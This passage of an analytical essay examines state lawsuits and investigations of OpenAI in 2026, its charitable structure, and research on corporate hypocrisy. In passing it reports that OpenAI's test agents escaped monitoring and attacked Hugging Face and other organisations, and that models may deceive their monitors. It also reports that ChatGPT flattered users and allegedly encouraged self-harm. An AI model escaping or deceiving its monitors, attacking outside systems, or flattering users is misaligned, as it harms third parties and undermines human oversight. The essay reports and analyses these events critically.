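OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to "single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said OpenAI takes misalignment (AI acting against its developer's instructions or goals) seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide standards.

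OpenAI has some evidence of good faith. After the incident, it published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). It also created a framework for disclosing misalignment. A court could reasonably take these steps into account when deciding what order to make or how large a penalty to impose, but later disclosure wouldn't make any misleading earlier statements true.

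The complaint about unequal treatment is a weak defence to the deception claim. If OpenAI misdescribed its own monitoring, it doesn't matter that other companies' models also misbehave, because those companies may have promised less or kept their promises.

Whether anyone knows how to contain AI agents reliably matters more to the nuisance claim, where a court must decide whether OpenAI behaved unreasonably. If nobody does, OpenAI can argue that it was no more careless than its rivals. But this argument could also hurt OpenAI, because if every major laboratory knew that its models might escape or deceive their monitors, an escape was easier to foresee, and a careful company would have had more reason to strengthen its safeguards before the test.

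### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida had sued five months earlier over a product OpenAI was already selling. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a ten-count complaint on 1 June 2026 against five OpenAI entities and Altman personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Uthmeier's office lists both the Foundation and OpenAI Group among the defendants.

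| | Florida, June 2026 | California, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged danger | ChatGPT's effects on its users | Tests of experimental models |
| Disputed assurances | ChatGPT is safe and suitable for families | OpenAI monitors its tests and runs them securely |
| Legal claims | Consumer law, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance | Unfair competition, public nuisance |
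| Individual defendant | Altman | None named |
| Civil penalty | Up to $10,000 per violation | $2,500 per violation from each defendant |

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI put speed and commercial gain before safety and disregarded warnings from experts inside and outside the company. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*, he accuses it of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe when it could encourage violence or self-harm. He also says that ChatGPT addicts users, harms their thinking and collects children's data without proper parental oversight.

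The assurances at issue in Florida's case are somewhat vaguer than those in California. OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* describes marketing that included messages to parents and a campaign about a chatbot that helped with a family farm. A cheerful advertisement about a farm is close to puffery. Telling parents that a product is suitable for teenagers is more serious, because they might rely on that claim when deciding whether to let their child use it. A court would consider what the advertisements implied as a whole and what OpenAI knew about the risks.

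Even if OpenAI's marketing were puffery, Florida would still have other claims. Negligence depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care, and strict liability can make a company pay for a defective product even if it was careful. Both require Florida to show that ChatGPT helped cause the harm, which may be difficult when a user was troubled before the conversations began. The claims against Altman may also be difficult, since a chief executive isn't personally liable for everything a company does. Florida would have to connect him to particular decisions or statements.

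Eight more states sued in October, again under consumer protection laws. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quoted OpenAI's response that it wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company." OpenAI also said it had built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. That statement is specific enough for a court to check, so it could help OpenAI if the protections work as described and hurt it if they don't.

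### The same lawsuits without the charity

If OpenAI had been an ordinary company since 2015 but had built the same models, made the same claims about testing and let the same agents attack Hugging Face, California could still accuse it of deceiving the public and creating a nuisance. Bonta could still subpoena its records and complain if it withheld them. Florida could still make its claims about ChatGPT, because they depend on what the product does and how OpenAI marketed it.

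A lawsuit from the same month supports this. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same California law. Their legal theory does not depend on OpenAI's structure, since they also use it against Google and Meta, which no charity controls. The nonprofits have not yet won anything, and as private plaintiffs they will have to show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property.

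Someone who knows that a charity controls OpenAI, and that the charity's committee can stop a dangerous model, may take the company's assurances about safe testing more seriously. A state could use that context to argue that a vague assurance misled people. The effect is probably modest, since customers also trust ordinary companies with good reputations, and many ChatGPT users may not know about the charity.

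Because OpenAI's structure includes a charity, the Foundation, California can name a second defendant that might owe penalties. But the Foundation would pay any penalties from assets that the law already reserves for a public purpose, so Bonta would be taking money that he is also supposed to protect.

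## The argument that claiming a public mission earns stricter scrutiny

The law on false statements applies to OpenAI much as it applies to Google, so anyone who thinks OpenAI owes the public more than an ordinary company does needs another argument. The most common one is moral. OpenAI asked people to trust it because it was working for humanity, and many did, so it should now have to show that it deserved their trust.

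The argument goes like this:

1. OpenAI claimed to act for the benefit of all humanity.
2. This claim brought it donations, staff, trust and political goodwill.
3. Whoever benefits from such a claim owes an account of their conduct, measured against the claim.
4. So OpenAI owes more of an account than a company that claimed nothing.

OpenAI claimed a public mission two years before the Charter, when it applied for tax exemption and described its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to "benefit humanity as a whole", as Lévesque notes. Google DeepMind and Anthropic make similar claims, so the argument applies to them too if it is sound, though only OpenAI made its claim the legal purpose of a charity.

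### What the claim brought in

The tax exemption is the clearest benefit OpenAI got from claiming a public mission, and a company run for shareholders could not have obtained it. American donors could deduct their gifts from their taxable income, so taxpayers indirectly bore part of the cost. Musk gave roughly $40 million. He might have invested the same amount in an ordinary company, but he would have expected shares in return.

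Claiming a public mission also seems to have helped OpenAI hire people. In April 2025, twelve former employees who had worked there between 2018 and 2024 tried to file a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit. The Decoder reported that they called the nonprofit structure a critical condition of their involvement. According to Firstpost, they argued that ending the nonprofit's control would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders". Fortune (2025) quoted a harsher statement, that OpenAI had used its Charter and mission all along "as a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public."

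OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would remain and its mission would stay the same. It also mentioned that some of the twelve now worked at Anthropic, a competitor. Judge Gonzalez Rogers declined to accept the brief because its factual claims did not help with the legal questions she was then deciding.

Twelve people who chose to join a lawsuit may not be typical of OpenAI's employees. In November 2023 more than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, an ordinary company, so by then most of the staff can't have thought it essential to work for a nonprofit. The mission probably mattered more to recruits in 2018, before OpenAI had a famous product or stock worth billions.

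The evidence that OpenAI's mission won it political goodwill is weaker. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that regulating AI was essential. Public Citizen later wrote that people widely took this as a sign that OpenAI differed from Big Tech because of its nonprofit mission. That is a critic's recollection rather than a survey, and senators might have welcomed any technology executive who asked for rules.

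### The letter to California's governor

OpenAI was still using its nonprofit status in politics two years later. On 11 August 2025 Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about the AI safety rules California was considering. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat developers of the most advanced models as complying with its rules if they had signed up to a similar framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI, or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the European code, and it was already working with the federal agency that tests AI models.

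He argued mainly that separate state rules would duplicate existing ones, that states lacked the expertise to test for national security risks, and that inconsistent rules would help Chinese companies. Near the end, he added that "OpenAI is a non-profit dedicated to building AI that benefits all of humanity", and that safety standards were therefore part of its mission.

This was true of the organisation at the top of OpenAI's structure. But the capped-profit company built and sold the models, and it was then trying to remove the caps. OpenAI's lawyers had been more careful in May, when they told Attorney General Rob Bonta that OpenAI had been founded as a nonprofit, which still controlled it. When OpenAI answered the former employees in April, it stressed how ordinary its plans were, saying that its business would have the same structure as Anthropic and xAI. Each description fits some part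 of OpenAI, and being able to choose between them is convenient for the company.

The blog post *The Safe Harbor Trap* called Lehane's request "regulatory arbitrage", an attempt to be governed by the most lenient rules available. The charge is partly fair, because a developer helps to negotiate its own agreement with a federal agency. If any such agreement counted as compliance, developers could partly write their own rules. But Lehane asked for the same treatment for OpenAI's rivals. He used the mission to vouch for OpenAI's motives, and didn't suggest that a nonprofit deserved lighter regulation.

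It's also unclear that the sentence gained OpenAI anything. The 2025 letter shows that OpenAI thought its nonprofit status was worth mentioning to Newsom, but not that it influenced him. He signed SB 53, the state's AI safety law, the following month. In August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked California to add rules to that law and said it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry."

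The claim that OpenAI benefited from its mission is most convincing for the early years. Microsoft later invested billions because it hoped for a return, and most people presumably use ChatGPT because it is useful. Perhaps OpenAI would have attracted neither Microsoft nor these users without its first donors and researchers, but nobody can know how far the same founders would have got with an ordinary start-up.

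### When a benefit creates a debt

Suppose a café advertises that it gives a tenth of its profits to the local hospice, and some customers choose it for that reason. They can reasonably ask to see the figures, and the café owes them an explanation, because it got their money by telling them something they couldn't check for themselves. Customers of the café next door, which advertises only coffee, have no similar claim to ask about.

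This supports the third premise, but only for conduct that bears on the public claim. The café's promise obliges it to account for its donations, but gives nobody a special right to inspect its lease. Similarly, OpenAI's claim gives people a reason to ask how it weighs safety against sales, who gains from its technology and whether insiders profit at the mission's expense. It isn't a reason to hold OpenAI to a higher standard on unrelated matters, such as the design of its app icons.

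The café can also account for itself properly without having given any money. If it made no profit, a tenth of its profit is zero, and its figures will show that.

It is harder to explain why OpenAI would owe this account to the public, since most people, unlike its donors and early employees, gave it neither money nor work. The hospice didn't give the café anything either, yet it could fairly complain if the café used its name to sell coffee and kept the money. The public could complain on the same grounds, because OpenAI used everyone's name. Fortune reported that a 2025 open letter to the attorneys general from former employees and others called the public "OpenAI's beneficiaries". More than 50 Californian labour and nonprofit groups relied on a similar idea when they asked Bonta to hold OpenAI to its promise to benefit humanity, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good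 on Its Promises*.

With these limits, the argument shows that OpenAI owes the public an explanation on the subjects its claim covered, while a company that made no such claim would not owe one. But this duty is moral, so it doesn't give anyone the legal power to demand the explanation.

### Aspirations, good intentions and danger

One objection is that a mission statement is only an aspiration, and that sensible people ignore it because they know companies describe themselves in grand terms.

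But someone who announces an aspiration at least commits to trying. If a friend says she is training for a marathon, you can reasonably ask how the running is going, even if finishing is only an aspiration. Likewise, the public can expect OpenAI to show what it has given up for its mission. Zico Kolter's testimony that the safety committee had asked for two models to be delayed is evidence of that kind. OpenAI also gave the mission formal weight by placing it above profit in its operating agreement. The objection has some force against a goal this broad, so critics will get further by asking about specific commitments, such as the promise to publish a yearly report.

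Others worry that stricter standards penalize companies for good intentions. Critics have faulted OpenAI for years for removing its profit cap, but they have not faulted Meta for never having one. Future founders might conclude that it is safer not to make such commitments.

Stricter scrutiny could discourage companies from making public promises, but a company that stays silent gives up the donors, employees and sympathetic officials that promises attract. Admitting one's limits can also damage a reputation. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* reports six studies, with 3,545 people in total, in which people who said that lying is sometimes acceptable, and behaved accordingly, fared worse with others than people who condemned all lying but lied anyway. Those studies were about individuals, but if people treat companies similarly, a company has a strong reason to keep making grand claims even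 if it expects to be caught occasionally falling short of them.

Stricter scrutiny would mostly discourage founders who want the advantages of claiming a public mission without having to answer for it. It could also discourage a few sincere founders, such as those of a small laboratory that can't afford to document everything. Critics can reduce that risk by judging a company that admits a failure less harshly than one that hides it.

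The most serious objection is that duties should depend on how dangerous the work is. If two laboratories each build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, their charters make no difference to the potential victims, so a laboratory that claims no public mission has to be just as careful as one that does.

That is right about precautions, but a claim can add a duty without reducing anyone else's. If two haulage companies drive explosives past the same village, both must drive carefully. Suppose one of them also promised the villagers that it would avoid school hours, and in return they let it park on their land. If its lorry passes the school at half past eight, it owes them an explanation, even if the driver was careful and there was no accident. The other company doesn't have to explain its timetable in the same way.

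If an AI system does cause serious harm, the developer's broken promise is a small part of what went wrong. As AI becomes more dangerous, more of any laboratory's duty will come from that danger and less from what the laboratory once said about itself. Someone who accepts the moral argument should therefore want more scrutiny of OpenAI, without wanting less scrutiny of a rival that never claimed a public mission.

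### Promise, benefit and hypocrisy

People who make this argument usually complain that OpenAI made a promise, gained from it, and pretends to be better than it is. These complaints don't have to occur together.

A baker tells her town that she will give unsold bread to a shelter. Nobody pays attention, and her sales stay the same. A year later she announces that she is stopping because it is too much trouble. She has broken a promise, but she gained nothing from making it, and she isn't a hypocrite, since she was open about stopping.

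A newspaper mistakenly describes a bottled-water company as a charity, and sales double. The managers know why people are buying and decide to keep quiet. Although the company never claimed to be a charity, they owe their customers a correction because they are profiting from a false belief.

The head of a laboratory who gives a speech attacking rivals for skipping safety tests is a hypocrite if his own laboratory skips them too. This is true even if he never promised to run the tests and wins no admiration because everyone in the audience knows his laboratory skips them.

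For OpenAI, each complaint leads to a somewhat different duty.

| Ground | What OpenAI would owe | To whom | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | An explanation of whether it kept its word | Everyone, since the Charter promises something to all of humanity | Keeping the promise, or being released from it |
| Benefit received | Evidence that it used what it was given as it said it would | Mainly donors, early employees and taxpayers | Using the benefit that way, or giving it back |
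| Hypocrisy | An admission, then better conduct or more modest claims | Anyone the claim misled | Words that match its conduct |

OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity is the best reason for the wider public to expect OpenAI to account for its actions, because it covers people whether or not they gave OpenAI anything. The promise is also difficult to cancel, because the people it was made to would have to release OpenAI from it, and nobody can easily speak for humanity. The two attorneys general who agreed not to oppose the recapitalization legally represent the public, but it would be a stretch to say that they released OpenAI from a moral promise to people in other countries.

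The benefit OpenAI received gives donors and employees a more concrete complaint. It is a weaker reason for lasting public scrutiny, because a company can repay such a debt. If OpenAI had returned every donation with interest in 2019, its donors would have had much less to complain about.

Hypocrisy is a poor reason to start scrutinising a company, even though it is what makes people angriest. Critics must find a gap between OpenAI's words and its conduct before they can charge it with hypocrisy, and finding that gap requires the information that scrutiny is supposed to produce. OpenAI's promises justify asking questions even when it has done nothing wrong. Critics also don't always mean the same thing by "hypocrisy". Wagner, Korschun and Troebs, in *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, found that people come to see a company as hypocritical either because it deceived them or merely because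 it behaved inconsistently. OpenAI's critics can easily show inconsistency, for example by comparing the capped-profit company with what replaced it. Deception is a much more serious charge and needs evidence of what OpenAI's leaders intended or knew.

### Why people dislike hypocrites

Whether OpenAI ought to meet a higher standard is a separate question from whether people hold it to one. Psychologists have studied the second question mostly by asking people to judge invented characters.

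Jillian Jordan and three colleagues at Yale ran five such studies, published in 2017 as *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*. They suspected that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal, since someone who condemns cheating implies that they don't cheat. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, 619 participants in the first study read about an athlete taking banned drugs, a student cheating in an exam, an employee missing a deadline and a hiker being unfaithful. In some versions, the character they had to judge condemned the behaviour. Participants thought better of a character who did this, but only if they knew nothing about how that character really behaved.

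In the second study, characters made a better impression by criticising a bad act than by saying that they didn't do it. But in the third study, people thought worse of someone who illegally downloaded music after condemning it than of someone who did so after flatly denying that they did it.

The fourth study supports the paper's explanation most directly. Some characters condemned a bad act but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. People judged these "honest hypocrites" no more harshly than those who did the same thing and said nothing. In the fifth study, admitting to a different, equally serious wrong didn't make people judge hypocrites less harshly.

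If people dislike hypocrites for gaining a reputation they haven't earned, their reaction is close to the moral argument about OpenAI. It also suggests that OpenAI's riskiest statements are those that implied it was better than its rivals. When the nonprofit claimed to be free of any need "to generate financial return", it implicitly criticized laboratories that have to make money. A company that has implied that profit corrupts its rivals will look worse for pursuing profit than one that only said it had good intentions.

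The result about honest hypocrites is probably consistent with the finding that people punish candour about lying, because an honest hypocrite still defends the rule. People seem readier to forgive "lying is wrong, and I have done it" than "lying is sometimes fine". If so, OpenAI would do better to admit that it has fallen short of its mission than to argue that the mission never required much.

Experiments about companies have produced similar results. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009), in *Corporate hypocrisy*, ran three experiments in which people learned about a company's stated social values and about conduct that contradicted them. People saw more hypocrisy when the company had announced its values before the bad news than after it. Sometimes the company would have been better off saying nothing. It could limit the damage by warning people beforehand that it might not always live up to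 its values.

Nonprofits may face a further penalty. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Post-Scandal Apologies From Nonprofit and Commercial Organizations*, which describes two experiments with 805 people, notes that the public punishes nonprofits more harshly than companies for the same wrongdoing. It isn't clear whether people would see OpenAI as a nonprofit or a company. ChatGPT users who have never heard of the charity would have no reason to judge OpenAI more harshly because of it.

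### When a good reputation protects

Stock-market research gives a more mixed picture. *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value* (Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen, 2009) examined how share prices moved after 178 lawsuits and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003, to test whether good works lead investors to give a company the benefit of the doubt when it gets into trouble. Good works aimed at society at large did reduce the fall in share price, but programmes for the company's own trading partners, such as customers and suppliers, did not, perhaps because they look more like ordinary business.

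If the same holds for OpenAI, its charity could earn it gentler treatment rather than harsher. The Foundation's $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience is the kind of spending that had this effect.

A reputation for social responsibility doesn't always protect a company in a crisis. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen was disgraced for its audits of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its losses, investors also marked down Andersen's other clients. Accounting researcher Manuel Sanchez found that social responsibility did not protect those clients, according to the University of Arkansas' *Social Responsibility Does Not Mitigate Negative Market Response Due to Crisis*. This makes sense if investors were worried about false accounts, because a company's donations to schools are very weak evidence that its profits are real.

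Janney and Gove (2011), in *Reputation and corporate social responsibility aberrations, trends, and hypocrisy*, studied the mid-2000s scandal in which many American companies were found to have backdated stock options. The companies had pretended to grant the options on an earlier day, when the share price was lower, which secretly made them more valuable to executives. Companies with a good general record on social responsibility lost less of their value when this came out. But companies known specifically for good corporate governance lost more, because backdating was a failure of governance.

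*Shame on who?* (Nardella, Brammer and Surdu, 2020) complicates this further by considering whether anyone has proved the wrongdoing. It matched Fortune magazine's 2005 to 2012 ratings of large companies with reports of corporate misconduct, giving 1,518 yearly observations. Executives, directors and financial analysts provide the ratings each year, on a scale from 0 to 10.

Reports of misconduct alone did not lower a company's rating. When a court found a company guilty, its rating fell by about 0.12 points on average, but by 0.32 points if it was in the top quarter for social performance. Companies in the bottom quarter had their largest drop, about 0.65 points, when the victims were vulnerable people, such as children or the very poor, even without a guilty verdict. Nardella and colleagues think raters already expected the worst of these companies and didn't wait for proof.

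These changes are modest on a ten-point scale, and because the researchers tested many combinations, some of the patterns may be due to chance. The raters were business insiders, who may judge a company differently than its customers would.

### Why the findings point both ways

Most of these results are compatible if a good reputation affects how people interpret bad news. While the facts are unclear, people assume that a company they admire made an honest mistake. Once they are sure it did wrong, the same reputation makes them feel deceived. In the psychological experiments, participants usually knew exactly what the character had done, so they had little reason to give the benefit of the doubt. Investors reacting to a new lawsuit usually know much less.

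It also matters whether the misconduct contradicts what the company is known for. *CEO hypocrisy*, a paper on public reactions to excessive executive pay, predicts that people condemn an executive more when the company is known for doing good in the same moral area as the offence. For example, a food charity would look worse for selling spoiled food than for paying its rent late.

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. A share price reflects how much money investors expect a company to lose, so an investor disgusted by a company might still keep the shares because customers won't leave. The psychologists measured trust and liking, which can fall a long way without reducing sales.

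On this reading, a proven safety failure would hurt OpenAI more than any other kind of failure, because it has talked about safety more than almost anything else. The jury in Musk's case never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity, so the company's admirers could keep assuming they hadn't. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is a greater risk. If a court finds that OpenAI misled the public about how it tested its models, its reputation for caring about safety could start to harm the company instead of protecting it.

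None of these studies tested an AI company, but researchers could easily do so by describing an escape like the one in July 2026 to three groups of people. One group would read that the laboratory was an ordinary company, another that a charity controlled it, and the third that it had promised to put humanity first. If the last two groups reacted differently, the results would also show whether people care more about OpenAI's structure or its promises.

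## Whether scrutiny follows structure or size and danger

OpenAI's promises alone don't explain why so many officials sent it subpoenas and letters in 2026, though people may judge it more harshly because of them. OpenAI also makes one of the most widely used products in the world, and its AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers. Any company with that record would attract investigators. If most of the scrutiny comes from OpenAI's size and the danger of its technology, the charity and the mission add less to its accountability than one might infer from the number of investigations.

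### What each explanation predicts

Both explanations predict that OpenAI will face a lot of scrutiny, so counting investigations doesn't show which is right. Their predictions differ on which other companies officials investigate, what officials ask, which laws they use and when they act.

| | If structure attracts scrutiny | If size and danger attract scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Other companies | Anthropic faces some similar demands, Google and Meta few | Any company with a similar product or incident faces similar demands |
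| Subject | The mission, the charity's money, conflicts of interest | Users' safety, children, privacy, security |
| Legal ground | Charity law and OpenAI's promises to the states | Laws that bind every company |
| Timing | When OpenAI changes its structure | After an incident, or as a product spreads |

Each explanation fits part of OpenAI's history. In 2024 and 2025 California and Delaware asked mainly about the restructuring and used their powers over charities. Google has no charitable owner, so the states could not have asked it what such an owner would receive. In May 2026 James Comer's House committee asked whether executives had used charitable funds to benefit their own investments. But after the Hugging Face attack in July, officials asked mostly about security and safeguards, and the states relied mainly on consumer law.

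A company doesn't have to be large or have a charitable owner to worry attorneys general. In October 2026 Delaware joined other states in filing a notice in the bankruptcy of Character Technologies, a start-up with no charitable owner that makes the chatbot Character.AI. According to State of Delaware News' *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026), the states raised serious concerns about the company's safety and privacy practices and asked for protections for children.

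### OpenAI and its rivals

*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) identifies three features that long set OpenAI apart from ordinary start-ups: a nonprofit in full control, caps on returns, and rules that put safety before profit. OpenAI has since dropped the caps, and it now puts its mission first only on safety and security matters.

Anthropic is the closest comparison. It is also a public benefit corporation, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of its directors. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, and that one share, held through a company of Anthropic's seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Like the OpenAI Foundation, the trust takes the choice of most directors away from investors. But the trust isn't a charity, so no attorney general supervises it as one.

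Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are ordinary corporations whose shareholders elect the directors, but their founders own shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't replace the board without him. Shareholder elections therefore don't always act as a check on an ordinary company.

| Who can demand an account | On what ground | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Meta |
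|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general, as supervisors of charities | The charity's purpose | Yes, from the Foundation | No | No |
| California and Delaware | The commitments of October 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| Whoever elects the directors | The power to choose the board | The Foundation | Mainly the trust | Shareholders, chiefly the founders |
| Large shareholders | The duty to balance profit with a public benefit | Yes | Yes | No |
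| The SEC and investors | The disclosure rules for listed companies | After a listing | Partly, since it filed to go public | Yes |
| Consumer regulators | Unfair or deceptive practices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Congress | Its power to investigate | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the first two rows are unique to OpenAI.

However, OpenAI discloses less about its finances than the other three. Alphabet and Meta have published audited accounts for years. Anthropic's public filing of November 2026, which Lévesque cites, shows an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year. OpenAI's draft filing is still confidential. Anthropic has no charity above it, but it disclosed more than OpenAI because it was further along in going public.

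### Four rounds of questions in 2026

Officials sent OpenAI four major sets of demands between June and October.

| Month | Who asked | Legal ground | Who had to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 42 attorneys general, through a New York subpoena | Apparently consumer protection law | OpenAI |
| August | 15 Republican attorneys general, by letter | Consumer protection and data privacy law | OpenAI |
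| September | Senators from both parties, by letter | Congress's power to investigate | OpenAI |
| October | The Federal Trade Commission, by subpoena | The ban on unfair or deceptive practices | OpenAI and Anthropic |

The content of the demands is evidence against the idea that OpenAI's structure attracts attention. The apparent evidence for it is that OpenAI seems to have been the only target of the first three.

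In June, New York's attorney general served the subpoena days after OpenAI filed confidentially for a public share sale, as Stan (2026) reports in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. It covered advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, health data, the treatment of children and older people, and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. These are typical subjects for a consumer investigation, and none depends on OpenAI having a charity. Only California and Delaware have reviewed OpenAI's restructuring as supervisors of its charity, so at least 40 of the 42 attorneys general had no such supervisory role.

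The Wall Street Journal, quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026), described the investigation as the latest in a series of state legal actions against AI companies. The states may have sent this subpoena only to OpenAI, but they were also pursuing other AI companies.

Fifteen Republican attorneys general wrote to Altman on 3 August. They told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack and asked for internal messages and model logs (Knowles, 2026, *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*). They also wanted protection for employees who report harmful conduct. Neither California nor Delaware was in the group.

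A letter can't force a company to hand anything over, but a company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks penalties in a later lawsuit. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, followed the letter with a subpoena three weeks later. His investigation concerns the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

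In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reported that senators from the two parties sent separate queries. The senators sat on a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Congress can investigate almost any subject on which it might legislate, so the senators needed no legal connection to OpenAI's charity to question the company.

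The August and September letters concerned a single attack by OpenAI's models, so it would have made little sense to send the same questions to Google. OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out would better support the structural explanation if an ordinary company had caused a similar incident and officials had left it alone.

The FTC sent demands of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. It asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and planned to make top executives testify, according to Curi's *Scoop* (2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

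The FTC opened its investigation before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC was also looking into METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. The investigation is therefore hard to explain as a reaction to one OpenAI incident or to OpenAI's ownership.

The October demands show that scrutiny extends beyond OpenAI, but they are an imperfect test of whether it follows structure or size and danger, because Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation with a grand mission. An investigation of Google or Meta over a similar incident would be a better test. The suit that Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed in November helps somewhat because it names Google and Meta as well as OpenAI, but it comes from campaigners, not the government.

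Structure could still affect how quickly officials act, but it does not appear to have made California faster to issue a subpoena. California and Delaware already knew OpenAI well from the restructuring, and California was entitled to quarterly meetings with its executives. Yet California's subpoena, which Bonta announced around 1 October, came more than five weeks after one from Alabama, which has no special agreement with OpenAI. Bonta may have waited because he could get information in other ways.

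Bonta explained his investigation in general terms, saying that companies developing these models have "a moral and legal responsibility" to make sure the models don't carry out or enable cyberattacks (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). By then OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations, a number that alone would justify investigating any company.

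### Rules based on capability or a signature

California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, regulates companies based on what they build and how much revenue they have. As passed in 2025, it covers "frontier developers", meaning those that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

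Computing power roughly measures how capable a model might be, and revenue measures a company's size, so the California legislature's tests are much like those in the size-and-danger explanation. A charity that exceeded both thresholds would have the same duties as Google, and a small public benefit corporation that exceeded neither would have none.

Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report certain serious incidents to the state, and not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI probably did not have to report the Hugging Face attack under the law as passed, because most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The same would have been true for an ordinary company.

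SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers, whoever employs them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Duball reports that one of them had been OpenAI's contact with the evaluators METR and Redwood Research during reviews of the Hugging Face attack. The law mainly protects reports to government officials and to certain people inside the company, so it may not cover sharing information with evaluators. OpenAI's mission doesn't protect such sharing, though people might expect a charity for humanity to want outsiders well informed.

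Companies that signed the White House commitments of September 2026 promised stronger internal oversight and independent audits, but the framework isn't legally binding. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. These six include ordinary corporations, a public benefit corporation with a trust and another under a charity.

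People familiar with the framework's origins told Semafor that Zuckerberg played a prominent part in conceiving it, so the head of an ordinary company helped design promises that OpenAI later made too. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies would have to make the commitments more specific. Until they do, a company could hire a friendly auditor for a narrow review and say it had met its commitments.

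Curi reports that in early October President Trump's AI task force responded to Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems by requiring the whole industry to report and fix such incidents immediately. OpenAI therefore got the same new obligation as Google and Meta because of an incident at Anthropic.

### Does structure change what companies do?

If corporate structure makes little difference to how a company behaves, officials have good reason to ignore it when deciding which companies to watch. In a study that the AI Now Institute published in November 2026, Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, investigated how much difference structure makes.

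Lévesque compared the legal structures and conduct of companies that describe their missions in similar words but have different legal forms. Google belongs to an ordinary corporation, and Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. OpenAI has been a charity, a capped-profit company and a public benefit corporation, so one can also compare its conduct under each form.

Lévesque finds that all three follow the market, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest." The proposed reason is that advanced AI costs so much that companies have to keep raising money. Anthropic had raised more than $30 billion by September 2025, and OpenAI's losses in 2024 were larger than its revenue. In *Coming Soon*, a summary published two weeks before the study, Lévesque (2026) predicts that going public will weaken the incentive to put the mission first. But it would give activists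 new ways to press the companies as shareholders and more information to use against them.

Weiss similarly points out that giving formal power to people who care about safety does little to limit the informal power of investors, founders and large technology partners, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023.

Google depends less on new investors than OpenAI does because it can pay for much of its AI work from advertising profits. If Google still puts money first, the need to raise capital can't be the whole explanation. Google's shareholders want profits whether or not it needs to sell them new shares.

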